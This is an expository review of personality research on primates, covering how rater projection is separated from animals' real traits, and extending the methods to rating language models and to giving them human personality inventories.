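Attentiveness therefore appears in bonobos and capuchins but not in chimpanzees, which are much more closely related to bonobos than capuchins are. Bonobos and capuchins may have developed it separately. Uher (2008), in *Three Methodological Core Issues of Comparative Personality Research*, points out that similar traits in two species can reflect adaptation to similar environments instead of common descent. Her example is dogs, which share less of our ancestry than orangutans do but have adapted to living with us. The questionnaire's many words for clumsy and distracted animals may also have made an attentiveness factor likely, but they can't be the whole explanation, because raters used the same 54 items for chimpanzees in Japan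 and no such factor appeared.

Personality structure differs even between two kinds of capuchin. *Divergent personality structures of brown (Sapajus apella) and white-faced capuchins (Cebus capucinus)* compared 240 wild white-faced capuchins with 100 captive brown ones on 26 pairs of opposite words. It found three shared dimensions, including assertiveness and openness. Because one group was wild and the other captive, the species may differ less than the results suggest.

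A recent study weakens the evidence for the capuchin dimensions. *Personality in Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus apella)* (Paukner, Wooddell and Jolivald, 2026) compared the ratings of 26 monkeys from the 2013 analysis with observations of their daily behaviour and tests of their reactions to a new food, a toy and a rubber snake. Only 4 of 39 predicted associations held. The ratings partly agreed with the daily observations, but not with the novelty tests. Each monkey had been rated by two people and observed for ten minutes a week over six weeks, so the study may have missed some real associations.

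### Macaques and their social styles

Macaques are useful for comparing personality between species because their societies differ along a known scale, from despotic to tolerant. In despotic species, such as the rhesus macaque, high-ranking animals tolerate little from those below them. Bonnet macaques are more tolerant, and long-tailed macaques fall in between. If social life shapes personality structure, the personality factors should change along this scale.

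In *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca*, Pritchard, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2024) tested this on 328 wild monkeys: 150 rhesus, 101 long-tailed and 77 bonnet macaques. Trained observers rated the monkeys on 51 items. Three factors, named confident, sociable and active, appeared in every species. A fourth ran from irritable to equable (even-tempered), and its make-up differed between species as expected from their social styles.

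Social style may not be the cause. The bonnet macaques lived near a small town, while the other two species lived near cities and had more access to human food. Different people also rated each species. Pritchard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of social style from those of contact with people.

They also describe an earlier study in which Adams and colleagues compared six macaque species using a questionnaire based on the Big Five. A friendliness factor, combining parts of extraversion and agreeableness, appeared in all six species, and openness appeared in five. The personality structures of the despotic species were more similar to one another than to those of the other species. The agreement between two studies that used different questionnaires makes it more plausible that social style influences personality structure.

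Comparing dimensions by name alone can hide differences between species. Researchers have reported a dimension called "opportunism" in several macaque species. In Assamese and Barbary macaques, it covers jealousy, manipulation and bullying. *Personality traits and their correlation with behavior in the bonnet macaque* uses the same word for vigilance combined with cleverly taking chances for gain, such as stealing food.

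Factors can also differ within a species depending on the kind of data used. *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations* (Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada, 2026) studied 32 free-ranging Japanese macaques. The ratings gave dimensions of dominance, anxiety and friendliness, while the behavioural records gave closeness to relatives and grooming of animals outside the family. Neither behavioural dimension predicted any of the three from the ratings, although monkeys rated as dominant held higher ranks.

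The monkeys may still have an anxiety or friendliness dimension, because Katayama and colleagues kept only seven behavioural measures. They had dropped the rates of threats and aggression, which varied too much over time. "Aggressive" and "irritable" were among the main words for the rated anxiety dimension, so the remaining measures were unlikely to reproduce it. Neumann, Agil and colleagues (2013), in *Personality of Wild Male Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)*, found four factors in the behavioural records of another macaque species: anxiety, aggressiveness, sociability and connectedness. In playback experiments, they also found that boldness was independent of anxiety and aggressiveness.

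The number of dimensions also depends on the statistical rule used to choose it. In wild common marmosets, *Temporal consistency and ecological validity of personality structure in common marmosets* found five dimensions with one widely used rule, but only two with a stricter test that compares the results with random data.

### Starting from what a species does

All the questionnaires above limit what researchers can find, because the choice of words affects which factors appear. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, recall that in chimpanzees, a list of adjectives first written for rhesus macaques gave three factors (confident, excitable and sociable), while the list based on the Big Five gave six.

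Uher and Asendorpf argue that the lexical hypothesis does not apply to other species, because people interact with other animals far less than with one another. Asking experts to suggest traits is also risky, because they may think first of traits that stand out to humans.

Jana Uher therefore proposed a bottom-up method, called the behavioural repertoire approach. It has four steps:

1. Search the biological literature on the species for behaviours that all its members show and for the situations they typically meet. Studies that have nothing to do with personality are especially useful, because earlier ideas about traits have not influenced them.
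2. Put the behaviours and situations into a matrix, and combine them into behaviour–situation units. Each unit is a possible trait.
3. Merge narrow units into broader ones where necessary, and choose ways to measure them.
4. Test whether individuals differ on each unit and whether the differences last. Only then use factor analysis to look for broad dimensions.

For example, an ape's possible reactions to an unfamiliar object give several units. Noticing the object quickly suggests vigilance, and investigating it suggests curiosity. Playing with it, becoming excited, fleeing, and attacking it each suggest another trait. For great apes, the procedure produced 19 possible traits.

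### Twenty apes in sixteen situations

Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008), in *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, tested the 19 traits on 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo: five bonobos, five chimpanzees, five gorillas and five orangutans. They measured 76 behaviours in 14 laboratory tests and two group situations. One group situation was the wait for the afternoon feeding, and the other was the rest of the afternoon. Four apes of each species took part in the laboratory tests, which included the following:

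| Test | What happened | Trait and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Button box | Buttons that had released food stopped working | Persistency: time spent pressing |
| Honey grid | The ape picked honey from a panel while someone knocked nearby | Distractibility: less time spent on the honey |
| Hidden food | Ten small pieces of food were in the cage, without any signal | Vigilance: number found in ten minutes |
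| Masked human | A disguised experimenter silently offered grapes | Anxiousness: delay before taking the first grape |
| Food competition | Two apes reached for one piece of banana | Dominance: share of pieces won |

The researchers repeated most tests several times and ran the whole programme again after a break of about two weeks, which let them check whether the differences between apes lasted. On average, a trait score in the first period correlated at 0.77 with the same score in the second. The lowest correlations were 0.25 for sexual activity and 0.29 for impulsiveness.

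Behaviour was much less consistent from one situation to another. Aggressiveness scores in four situations correlated at 0.25 on average, and the mean correlation for eight traits was 0.19. For persistency, the correlation was -0.30, so apes that kept pressing the useless buttons tended to spend less time with the puzzle boxes in their enclosure.

Individual apes nevertheless had patterns of behaviour across situations that were stable over time. Some were more aggressive than others towards a keeper but less aggressive than others towards a masked stranger, and they showed the same pattern weeks later. The average stability of these patterns was 0.69. Uher and colleagues note that studies of people give similar results, with low consistency between situations and high stability over time.

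These results raise doubts about some of the 19 traits. If two measures of persistency correlate negatively, their average is hard to interpret as one trait. Uher and colleagues write that low consistency suggests more than one trait is involved. A language model could likewise persist at programming tasks but give up quickly on long arguments, and a single persistency score would hide this difference, which users need to know about.

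Uher and Asendorpf emphasise that the method found traits that models of human personality do not represent well, such as food orientation and sexual activity. The evidence for food orientation is good, because the trait had a stability of 0.83 and keepers' ratings agreed with the measurements. The case for sexual activity is weaker. It was the least stable trait in the behavioural data, although this may be because the researchers could record only part of it.

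They also asked ten keepers to rate the same apes in two ways. One form used a single adjective for each trait, such as "curious". The other described behaviour, for example that an ape often handles new objects for a long time. On average, the descriptions correlated at 0.56 with the measured behaviour and the adjectives at 0.35. The descriptions did better partly because they referred to behaviours that the researchers had measured. But some adjective ratings were unrelated to behaviour. For example, adjective ratings of how friendly an ape was to other apes had almost no correlation with how much it groomed them or sat in contact with them (-0.06), whereas the descriptions correlated at 0.63.

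The study's main limitation is that it never reached the last part of step four. It produced 19 candidate traits, but twenty animals are too few for a factor analysis, so we don't know which traits would combine into broader dimensions or whether those dimensions would differ between the four species.

It can also miss traits that earlier biologists never described, or that the chosen situations do not bring out. The apes lived in a zoo, so the researchers left out travelling and territorial behaviour. People also still decide which behaviours to group together as "curiosity", even though the behaviours come from the species.

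### A questionnaire from two sources

Large samples are easier to obtain with ratings than with weeks of tests. Freeman and colleagues still used ratings in their 2013 study but drew the items from a wider range of sources. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* (Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) describes how Freeman's team first collected a broad set of descriptors from earlier personality research, expert knowledge and ethograms, which are catalogues of a species' behaviour. Three experts then removed overlapping items and kept 41. The item "predictable" proved unreliable and was dropped, which left 40.

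Seventeen staff members at a research centre in Texas rated the chimpanzees, and analysis of the ratings gave six factors. Four have familiar names (agreeableness, extraversion, openness and dominance). The fifth, "methodical", combined being goal-oriented with caring for oneself. The sixth, "reactivity/undependability", combined being manipulative, jealous, temperamental and impulsive. Rawlings and colleagues compare it with human neuroticism, but their description of neuroticism in people does not include manipulation.

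Freeman and colleagues checked the factors against independent behavioural records. Chimpanzees rated as dominant displayed and attacked more and submitted less, and those rated as agreeable behaved more affectionately. The evidence for "methodical" was thinner, because the factor correlated only with intervening less often. Rawlings and colleagues had 50 of the chimpanzees rated again about ten years later. The animals had largely kept their order on dominance, but stability on the other five factors was poor to moderate.

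Combining the two sources lets researchers find a trait that appears in only one of them, which they could not do with a purely human list. They can still miss traits that appear in neither, and the three experts may have removed an item as redundant that would have behaved differently in the data. When a factor mixes items from both sources, researchers would have to analyse the two sets of items separately to find out which source produced it.

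### The five axes of behavioural ecology

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, mostly avoid questionnaires. They usually measure one or two of five traits: boldness (the response to risk), exploration (the response to new places or objects), activity, sociability and aggressiveness. The list comes from a 2007 review by Réale and colleagues, who offered it as a simplified working tool.

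Researchers can test the axes in almost any animal, whereas a questionnaire made for apes could not support such a wide comparison. Uher cites evidence for a dimension from shyness to boldness in molluscs, spiders, crustaceans, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals.

Koski (2014), in *Broader horizons for animal personality research*, accepts that the five traits are practical but objects to studying only these, mainly because the traits with the greatest consequences for a species may not be among them. For example, habitat defence may matter most to a solitary animal, while an animal in a stable group may depend more on friendly contacts. She adds that species may differ in how many important traits they have, and that researchers who measure only two traits cannot see how they relate to the others.

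Some of her best examples come from animals only distantly related to primates. In a cichlid fish whose members help raise one another's young, the more cooperative individuals disperse less and lay smaller clutches as adults. Great tits that solve problems well tend to be weaker competitors and to explore less. Neither cooperativeness nor problem-solving is among the five axes, though both are related to how these animals live.

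Maternal style is another candidate dimension. Mothers of many species differ consistently in how they treat their young, and in Japanese macaques the offspring of more rejecting mothers become independent earlier. A researcher who measured only boldness and activity would have no data on these differences.

It is also unclear what the standard tests measure. Researchers tested baboons for "boldness" with a model predator and with a new food, and the results differed. One test seemed to measure boldness and the other anxiety. Researchers have used "sociability" to describe a cowbird approaching another bird, the time a lizard spends in a shelter that smells of other lizards, and how often a chimpanzee grooms. Koski points out that nobody knows whether these behaviors reflect one trait or several.

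She proposes choosing traits based on the research question and the species' way of life. A study of how disease spreads, for example, should measure whatever affects how close animals come to one another. This makes the results more useful for that question but harder to compare across species, and such comparison was the original purpose of a standard list. Researchers can preserve some comparability by also measuring a few traits that the species share.

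### Abilities do not follow the human pattern either

The same problem arises with cognitive abilities, which concern what an animal can do rather than what it tends to do. In 2026 Manuel Bohn and colleagues reported on 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans that took six cognitive tests over a year and a half. Individual differences were fairly stable for most tasks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, so the apes had lasting strengths and weaknesses.

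The abilities grouped differently than they do in people. Performance was correlated across most of the non-social tasks, such as reasoning, but not across the social tasks, which included following a person's attention. A single score for "social intelligence" would therefore have combined unrelated results.

The sample was small, and Bohn notes that researchers have no tests designed to measure the different parts of ape cognition. The social tasks may therefore have failed to measure a common ability that apes do have.

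## How can an observer's projections be told apart from the subject's traits?

Suppose two keepers rate an orangutan as curious and playful. They may have seen it behave in both ways, or they may have seen only the curiosity and scored it high on playfulness because they believe that curious animals are playful. If enough raters share this belief, ratings of the two traits will correlate across animals and load on the same factor, even if curiosity and playfulness are unrelated in orangutans. This would be anthropomorphic projection, in which an observer reads human trait patterns into a subject that does not have them.

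Some psychologists think the risk of projection is serious. In Warwicker's 2012 BBC report, *Chimps' personalities are like people's, study says*, Clive Wynne calls anthropomorphism "a mistake" and says he thinks people naturally attribute human agency to almost anything that moves.

Agreement between raters cannot show whether they are describing the subject or projecting onto it, because shared beliefs produce agreement just as accurate observation does. Researchers have better evidence for ratings of people. Weiss points out that raters agree more about individuals they know well, which would be odd if they relied only on general beliefs about personality. He also cites twin studies suggesting that the traits within a dimension go together because the same genes influence them, not because raters assume they do. Researchers have no comparable twin data for apes, so they have had to find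 other tests.

### Hebb's defence of trait words

The psychologist Donald Hebb, in *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), defended human trait words on practical grounds. At the Yerkes Laboratories, where he studied chimpanzees, staff had tried to describe the adult animals' temperaments without human terms by recording what they did for two years. The records were "an almost endless series of specific acts" in which nobody could find any order. Words for emotions and attitudes described each animal quickly, and a newcomer who knew these descriptions could handle the chimpanzees more safely.

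Hebb thought words like "shy" were useful because they summarise behaviour over time. To call a chimpanzee's retreat "shy", an observer must know that the animal avoids strangers but not people it knows. If it avoided familiar people too, staff would call it nervous or afraid of humans. A record of a single retreat does not show whom the animal usually avoids.

Staff also declined to use emotion words when they did not recognise a pattern. A chimpanzee called Frank had seemed exceptionally friendly until he spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm and then bit it. The staff discussed the attack repeatedly, but nobody settled on an emotion to explain it.

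Hebb also reports a case in which the staff's impressions misled them. They thought that one chimpanzee, Bimba, was friendly but quick-tempered, and that another, Pati, hated people. They remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked, and Pati's as stealthy. A record kept later showed that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, and that she fairly often lured the observer within reach by seeming friendly. Bimba had more opportunities to attack because people came closer to her, but the staff's general impression of each animal had apparently changed what they remembered.

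"Friendly" therefore predicted how Bimba usually behaved, but the staff were wrong about how she attacked, which is what an attendant most needs to know. A trait word can be useful for some predictions even when people also draw false conclusions from it.

Hebb's evidence is also informal, because he does not count how often the staff's predictions came true. The failure of the two-year project does not show that behavioural records are useless, since Uher and colleagues later found stable differences between apes after choosing the behaviours and situations in advance.

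### Removing the raters

In 2012 Weiss, Mark Adams and colleagues published a direct test of whether observers project traits onto chimpanzees and orangutans. According to Warwicker, about 230 people at zoos and research centres in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan rated the apes on 40 to 50 items, using a seven-point scale.

An invented example shows how the test works. Ann and Ben rate three chimpanzees, and each cell gives the scores for "curious" and "playful":

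| | Kofi | Lena | Moja | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7, 5 | 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ben | 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Ape's average | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

Across the six pairs of scores, the two words correlate at 0.45. This figure mixes differences between the apes with differences between the raters, which researchers can separate in two ways:

- **Remove rater differences.** Subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. Ann and Ben now both give Kofi 2 and 2, Lena 0 and 0, and Moja -2 and -2. The correlation is 1, so the more curious apes are also the more playful ones.
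- **Remove ape differences.** Return to the original scores and subtract each ape's average. Ann now gives every ape 1 and -1, and Ben gives every ape -1 and 1. The correlation is -1, because Ann scores generously on "curious" and strictly on "playful", while Ben does the reverse.

Weiss, Adams and colleagues applied this idea to all the items and looked for dimensions in each set of adjusted scores. If the published dimensions came from the raters, they should appear when ape differences are removed. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *New research suggests apes have human-like personalities* (2012), removing rater differences reproduced the published dimensions, while removing ape differences gave a different set. The team also ran a multilevel factor analysis, which looked for factors in the differences between animals while letting the differences between raters correlate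 in any way. The resulting dimensions were again similar to the published ones.

The earlier dimensions for orangutans included counterparts of human extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness. Adams told the BBC that controlling for differences among observers "made no difference".

### What the removal can and cannot detect

Ann and Ben differ only in their scoring habits, but the method can also detect some beliefs about which traits go together. In a simplified form, a score is

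*x* = *m* + *A* + *R* + *e*

where *m* is the average score for the word, *A* is how far this ape differs from that average, *R* is the rater's habit with the word, and *e* is what this rater thinks of this particular ape beyond that, plus random error. Removing rater differences leaves *A* + *e*, and removing ape differences leaves *R* + *e*.

Suppose Ann thinks Kofi is more curious than Ben does. If she also believes that curious apes are playful, she will probably rate Kofi as more playful than Ben does. Their disagreements about the two words will then correlate in *e*. If beliefs like this had produced the published dimensions, traces of those dimensions should have remained after the researchers removed ape differences. They found different dimensions, which is good evidence against this kind of projection. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had analysed *e* alone, because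 large differences in scoring habits (*R*) could hide a pattern in *e*.

The method fails when raters share a belief and agree about the feature that triggers it. If Ann and Ben both know that Kofi is male, and both expect males to be bold and competitive, they will both rate him high on those traits. Their belief then becomes part of *A*, and subtracting each rater's average does not remove it. According to the abstract, shared ancestry explains the similarity between human and ape personality better than "anthropomorphic artefacts" do. That conclusion is too strong, because the analysis cannot rule out stereotypes that all the raters hold.

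Weiss adds indirect evidence from comparisons between species. Ratings of chimpanzees, bonobos and people on the ape questionnaire give different dimensions, which would be unlikely if raters simply imposed a human pattern on every species. But raters could still have different stereotypes for different species. A keeper who has heard that bonobos are peaceful might rate them accordingly.

A translation accident at Gombe, the Tanzanian national park, provides a small test of whether raters respond mainly to the trait words. The Swahili questionnaire for one chimpanzee community used the same adjective for "innovative" and "inventive", with a different description of behaviour below each. Weiss and colleagues found that scores on the two items correlated at only 0.22. Raters who looked only at the adjective should have given nearly identical scores, so they apparently read the descriptions.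 In a second community, whose raters saw two different adjectives, the correlation was 0.53, but the difference between the two correlations means little because the communities had different chimpanzees and mostly different raters.

### Checking ratings against behaviour

A more direct check is to record what the animals do. In a study of wild chacma baboons in Namibia, experienced observers rated each animal's boldness on a five-point scale, and researchers tested how the same baboons reacted to an unfamiliar food while foraging. Baboons with higher ratings were bolder in the test. But when the researchers sorted the animals into categories such as bold and shy, the agreement between ratings and test results varied with the number of categories and the cut-offs. The researchers suggest that raters draw on many situations, while the test covers only one.

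Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, reached a more negative conclusion from a much larger comparison. They had 49 people rate 150 capuchin monkeys at nine institutions. At one of these, a primate centre in Rome, they also took 146 behavioural measurements in 17 situations. They observed each monkey that took part in everything for about 31 hours over 60 days.

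The study covered 20 traits, which Uher and Visalberghi derived from the capuchins' known behaviour using the behavioural repertoire approach. Raters scored the monkeys on adjectives such as "anxious" and on descriptions of behaviour, such as sitting close to other group members. On average, the two kinds of rating correlated at 0.73 with each other, but at only 0.38 and 0.39 with recorded behaviour. The results varied greatly between traits:

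| Trait | Adjectives with descriptions | Adjectives with behaviour | Descriptions with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness to other monkeys | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Curiousness | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Playfulness | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Anxiousness | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Vigilance | 0.72 | -0.06 | -0.12 |
| Competitiveness | 0.90 | 0.01 | -0.03 |

The aggressiveness ratings clearly reflected the monkeys' behaviour. Raters also gave consistent answers about competitiveness on the two forms, but these were unrelated to the competitive behaviour the researchers measured. Raters may have shared a belief that aggressive monkeys are competitive, and so inferred competitiveness from the aggression they saw. Consistent with this, competitiveness loaded on the same factor as dominance and aggressiveness in the ratings of all 150 monkeys.

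Other explanations are possible. The tests may have measured a different kind of competitiveness than the raters had in mind. Some of the correlations with behaviour come from only about 15 monkeys, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Raters agreed poorly about which monkeys were "anxious" (0.42) or "vigilant" (0.34), so some of the low correlations with behaviour may reflect unreliable ratings rather than a shared false belief. The same people filled in both forms, which would raise the correlation between them.

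The differences between males and females are stronger evidence of projection. The ratings differed by sex on 12 of the 20 traits, but behaviour differed on only two, aggressiveness to other monkeys and dominance. Raters judged males to be much less anxious than females, while males scored slightly higher on the behavioural measures of anxiousness. Uher and Visalberghi suggest that the raters applied widespread stereotypes about men and women to the monkeys. Removing differences between raters would not correct this, because all the raters could see which monkeys were male.

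The comparison involved only 11 males and 16 females, so the behavioural measures could reliably detect only very large sex differences, of roughly 1.1 standard deviations or more, and may have missed smaller ones. But the raters missed a large age difference. Younger monkeys behaved more impulsively than older ones by 2.0 standard deviations, yet the ratings showed almost no difference between the age groups.

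A year later, Uher and Visalberghi asked six of the raters what the questionnaire items meant to them. One item described a monkey that jumps at the grate and may try to grab a person standing there. Some raters thought such a monkey felt threatened, while others thought it was bold. Only 54 to 61 per cent of the words and behaviours raters mentioned matched the trait the researchers had intended. Misunderstandings like these reduce agreement between raters, whereas projecting a shared stereotype increases it.

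Uher and Visalberghi conclude that taxonomies based on ratings describe how raters think and cannot reflect the structure of animals' behaviour. Their evidence does not support such a strong claim. Neither the ratings nor the behavioural measures were perfectly reliable, and correcting for this would raise the average correlation between them to between 0.5 and 0.6. They also had too few monkeys to run a factor analysis on the behavioural data, so they could not compare the structure of the ratings with that of behaviour.

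Weiss interprets the wider evidence more favourably. Researchers have found factors in the recorded behaviour of Hanuman langurs (a South Asian monkey), crested macaques and bonobos, and he considers these similar to the factors one would expect from ratings. He treats this as direct evidence that the rated dimensions are real. However, the comparison is fairly loose, because it often compares related species instead of using ratings and behavioural records from the same animals. When Katayama and colleagues compared both kinds of data for the same Japanese macaques, the factors did not match. *Long-term stability of chimpanzee personality* (Murray and Diaz, 2025) still describes a lack of research on whether ratings and behavioural records give similar measures.

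For now, ratings seem accurate for some traits and misleading for others, so researchers have to check each trait separately. Aggression and play are easy to see, but Weiss notes that in people, traits related to neuroticism are harder for others to judge. This may also be why the capuchins' rated anxiety matched their behaviour so poorly.

### Checking ratings against later events

Ratings can also be compared with later events. In 1973, researchers at Gombe rated 24 chimpanzees and described a female called Passion as more aggressive, depressed and distrustful than the other females. From 1975 onwards, Passion and her daughter killed and ate at least four infants of other females in their community. This is a single case, and nobody had predicted the killings, but they could not have influenced the 1973 ratings.

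Nearly forty years later, Weiss and colleagues asked 18 Tanzanian field assistants to rate the Gombe chimpanzees on a different questionnaire. The resulting dimensions corresponded to the 1973 ratings of the same animals. The field assistants had followed the chimpanzees for up to 35 years. Most had limited formal education and little or no English, so they are unlikely to have taken their views from academic theories of personality. But they may have known the animals' reputations, which can last for decades whether or not they are accurate.

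Death is harder for raters to influence. In *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* (2018), Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues followed 538 captive chimpanzees for 7 to 24 years after people had rated their personalities, and 187 died in that time. Among males, each additional standard deviation of agreeableness was associated with a 34 per cent lower risk of death at any given age (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 51). Adjusting for each animal's age when rated raised the figure to 39 per cent.

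Altschul and colleagues had predicted that all six chimpanzee dimensions would be linked to lifespan, but found no link for dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness or neuroticism. More open females seemed to live longer, but the link lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for age, perhaps because younger chimpanzees score higher on openness. Agreeableness had no clear link to lifespan in females.

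That leaves one robust association out of twelve, six for each sex. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46 per cent. The result for males is stronger than borderline, and it fits evidence from several other primates that more sociable animals live longer. But Altschul and colleagues had not expected the association to apply only to males, so the result needs to be repeated in another sample.

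If the result holds up, the ratings must contain some real information about the males. That would be true even if an undiagnosed illness made some males irritable and shortened their lives, because the illness would be a fact about them and not a projection. But the result would not show that the traits on the agreeableness scale occur together, which needs separate evidence. If low aggression alone protects males, a score that also includes sympathy and helpfulness will predict survival even if raters only assumed that unaggressive males have those qualities.

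### Ratings of language models

Researchers could apply the same analysis to language models by having people, other language models or both read transcripts and rate each model on the same words. No one seems to have published an analysis that removes rater differences from such ratings.

Data from language models would be better suited than data from zoos to separating raters' projections from subjects' traits, because every rater can assess every model using the same material. In the capuchin study, each monkey had one to five raters, all from its own institution, and average ratings differed between institutions on 37 of 52 items. Nobody could tell how much of this difference came from the monkeys and how much from the raters.

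Another invented example shows why this would not be enough. One person and two judge models (language models that assess other models' answers) rate three models. Each cell gives the scores for "polite" and "honest", and the last row shows how often each model admitted its own mistakes when asked:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7, 6 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Judge model 1 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
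| Judge model 2 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Mistakes admitted | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The correlation between rated politeness and rated honesty is 1 after removing rater differences and 0 after removing differences between the models. But in the behavioural record, rated politeness is unrelated to admitting mistakes. All three raters had inferred honesty from a polite tone, and because they agreed about which models were polite, the analysis could not detect the inference. The logic of the 2012 study would therefore wrongly imply that the raters did not create the connection, and that politeness and honesty form a single dimension in these models.

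This problem may be worse with AI raters than with keepers. Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce people's beliefs about which traits go together. Studies of word embeddings give only mixed support for this, and embeddings do not show how a model will rate a transcript. But if the ratings of people and judge models both reflect a belief that comes from the same writing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

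Judge models also have biases that affect different parts of the table. Some give high scores to everything. This bias belongs to *R* and is the easiest to correct, because subtracting each judge's average removes it. Many judges favour text written by themselves or by closely related models. This bias belongs to *e*, because it affects only certain pairs of judge and subject, and researchers can avoid it by leaving those pairs out.

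If every judge prefers long answers, models that write more will score higher on many trait words at once, and factor analysis may turn answer length into a broad dimension of quality. Removing rater differences will not help, because the bias is part of *A*. Researchers would have to use transcripts of similar length, or measure length and adjust for it. When judges compare two answers, the order in which they see them can also influence their judgment, so each pair should appear in both orders.

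A model's name can influence raters' scores, as a monkey's sex can. Raters who know which company made a model may score it on its reputation, so researchers should hide the name.

Researchers can also edit the evidence that raters see. To find out whether raters infer honesty from politeness, they could make a transcript's tone more polite without changing what the model admits or conceals, and have other raters score each version. If the honesty scores rise, the difference directly measures the raters' belief that polite models are more honest. Keepers can't run this kind of test on capuchins, because they can't change an animal's sex and leave the rest of its behaviour as it was.

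Hebb's practical argument for trait words was that they helped newcomers at Yerkes anticipate what a chimpanzee would do, and they did. As a further test, researchers could ask raters to predict how each model will behave in situations the raters have not seen, and then put the models in those situations. They would compare these predictions with simple forecasts based on how often each model had shown the behaviour before, to find out whether the trait scores add anything.

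## What do human personality inventories measure when a language model fills them in?

Researchers can also have language models fill in personality inventories, which removes the outside observer and the observer's beliefs about which traits go together. Some report that models' scores are as reliable as people's, while others report that the scores are very weak evidence of the traits named on the scales. Two of the studies that disagree used the same 300-item questionnaire.

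### A favourable test of 18 models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case for human inventories in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The work later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025).

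Calculating reliability requires respondents who differ from one another, so Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 simulated respondents for each model by varying the prompt. Each respondent combined one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with one of five ways of introducing a statement and one of five wordings of the answer scale.

Each simulated respondent rated 419 statements. These included a 300-item Big Five questionnaire called the IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and scales for related matters such as aggression and creativity. The model saw each statement separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones. This gave 523,750 answers per model, which had to pass four checks:

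| Check | What it required |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Cronbach's alpha and two similar measures of at least 0.70 |
| Convergent validity | A correlation of at least 0.60 between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait |
| Discriminant validity | That correlation had to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average |
| Criterion validity | Correlations with the related scales like those found in people |

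The results depended mostly on how developers had trained the model. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, failed. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions, did much better, especially the larger ones. Here are five of the 18, with sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) where the study gives them:

| Model | Alpha on the IPIP-NEO | Correlation for the same trait | Average lead over other traits |
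|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | -0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | -0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The high alphas are less impressive than they look, because alpha rises with the number of items. On a 60-item scale, an average correlation of 0.24 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.95. The traits also overlapped. For Flan-PaLM 540B, a trait's score correlated at 0.90 with the same trait on the other questionnaire and at about 0.39 (ignoring the sign) with the other four traits.

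Serapio-García and colleagues did not treat factor analysis as a proper test, because their simulated respondents reused the same 50 descriptions and so did not vary as separate individuals do. They did run an exploratory analysis that extracted five factors. Just over 72 per cent of the items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45 per cent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

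### Changing the scores on request

The same study tested whether a prompt could set a model's traits. The researchers used 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to ask for nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or more on average. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels. When the prompt set all five traits at once, each trait's score still moved by at least 2.5 points in the two best models.

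Four models also wrote social media posts in these characters, and a program built to infer personality from text rated the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with the program's ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

That comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the researchers asked for characters across the whole range of each trait, including extremes that are rare among people, and a wider range of scores usually produces higher correlations. The same adjectives also shaped the questionnaire answers and the posts. The result is useful for a developer who wants a chatbot to play a particular character, because it shows that the larger models can follow a description consistently in two tasks. It shows little about how a model behaves without such a description.

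*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) accepts that researchers can steer and measure trait scores, but cautions against treating the scores as evidence of a valid personality, partly because the order of the answer options can change them. Serapio-García told Cambridge Judge Business School that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

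### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were current models in 2023. They compared the models' answers with those of about one million people who had taken the same questionnaire online.

To measure the tendency to agree, the researchers reversed the scores on items that describe the opposite of a trait, so that 5 became 1 and 4 became 2. They then subtracted the average score on these items from the average score on the others. A respondent who answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" gets 4 - 2 = 2. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of people but not statistically unusual. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5, which was statistically unusual.

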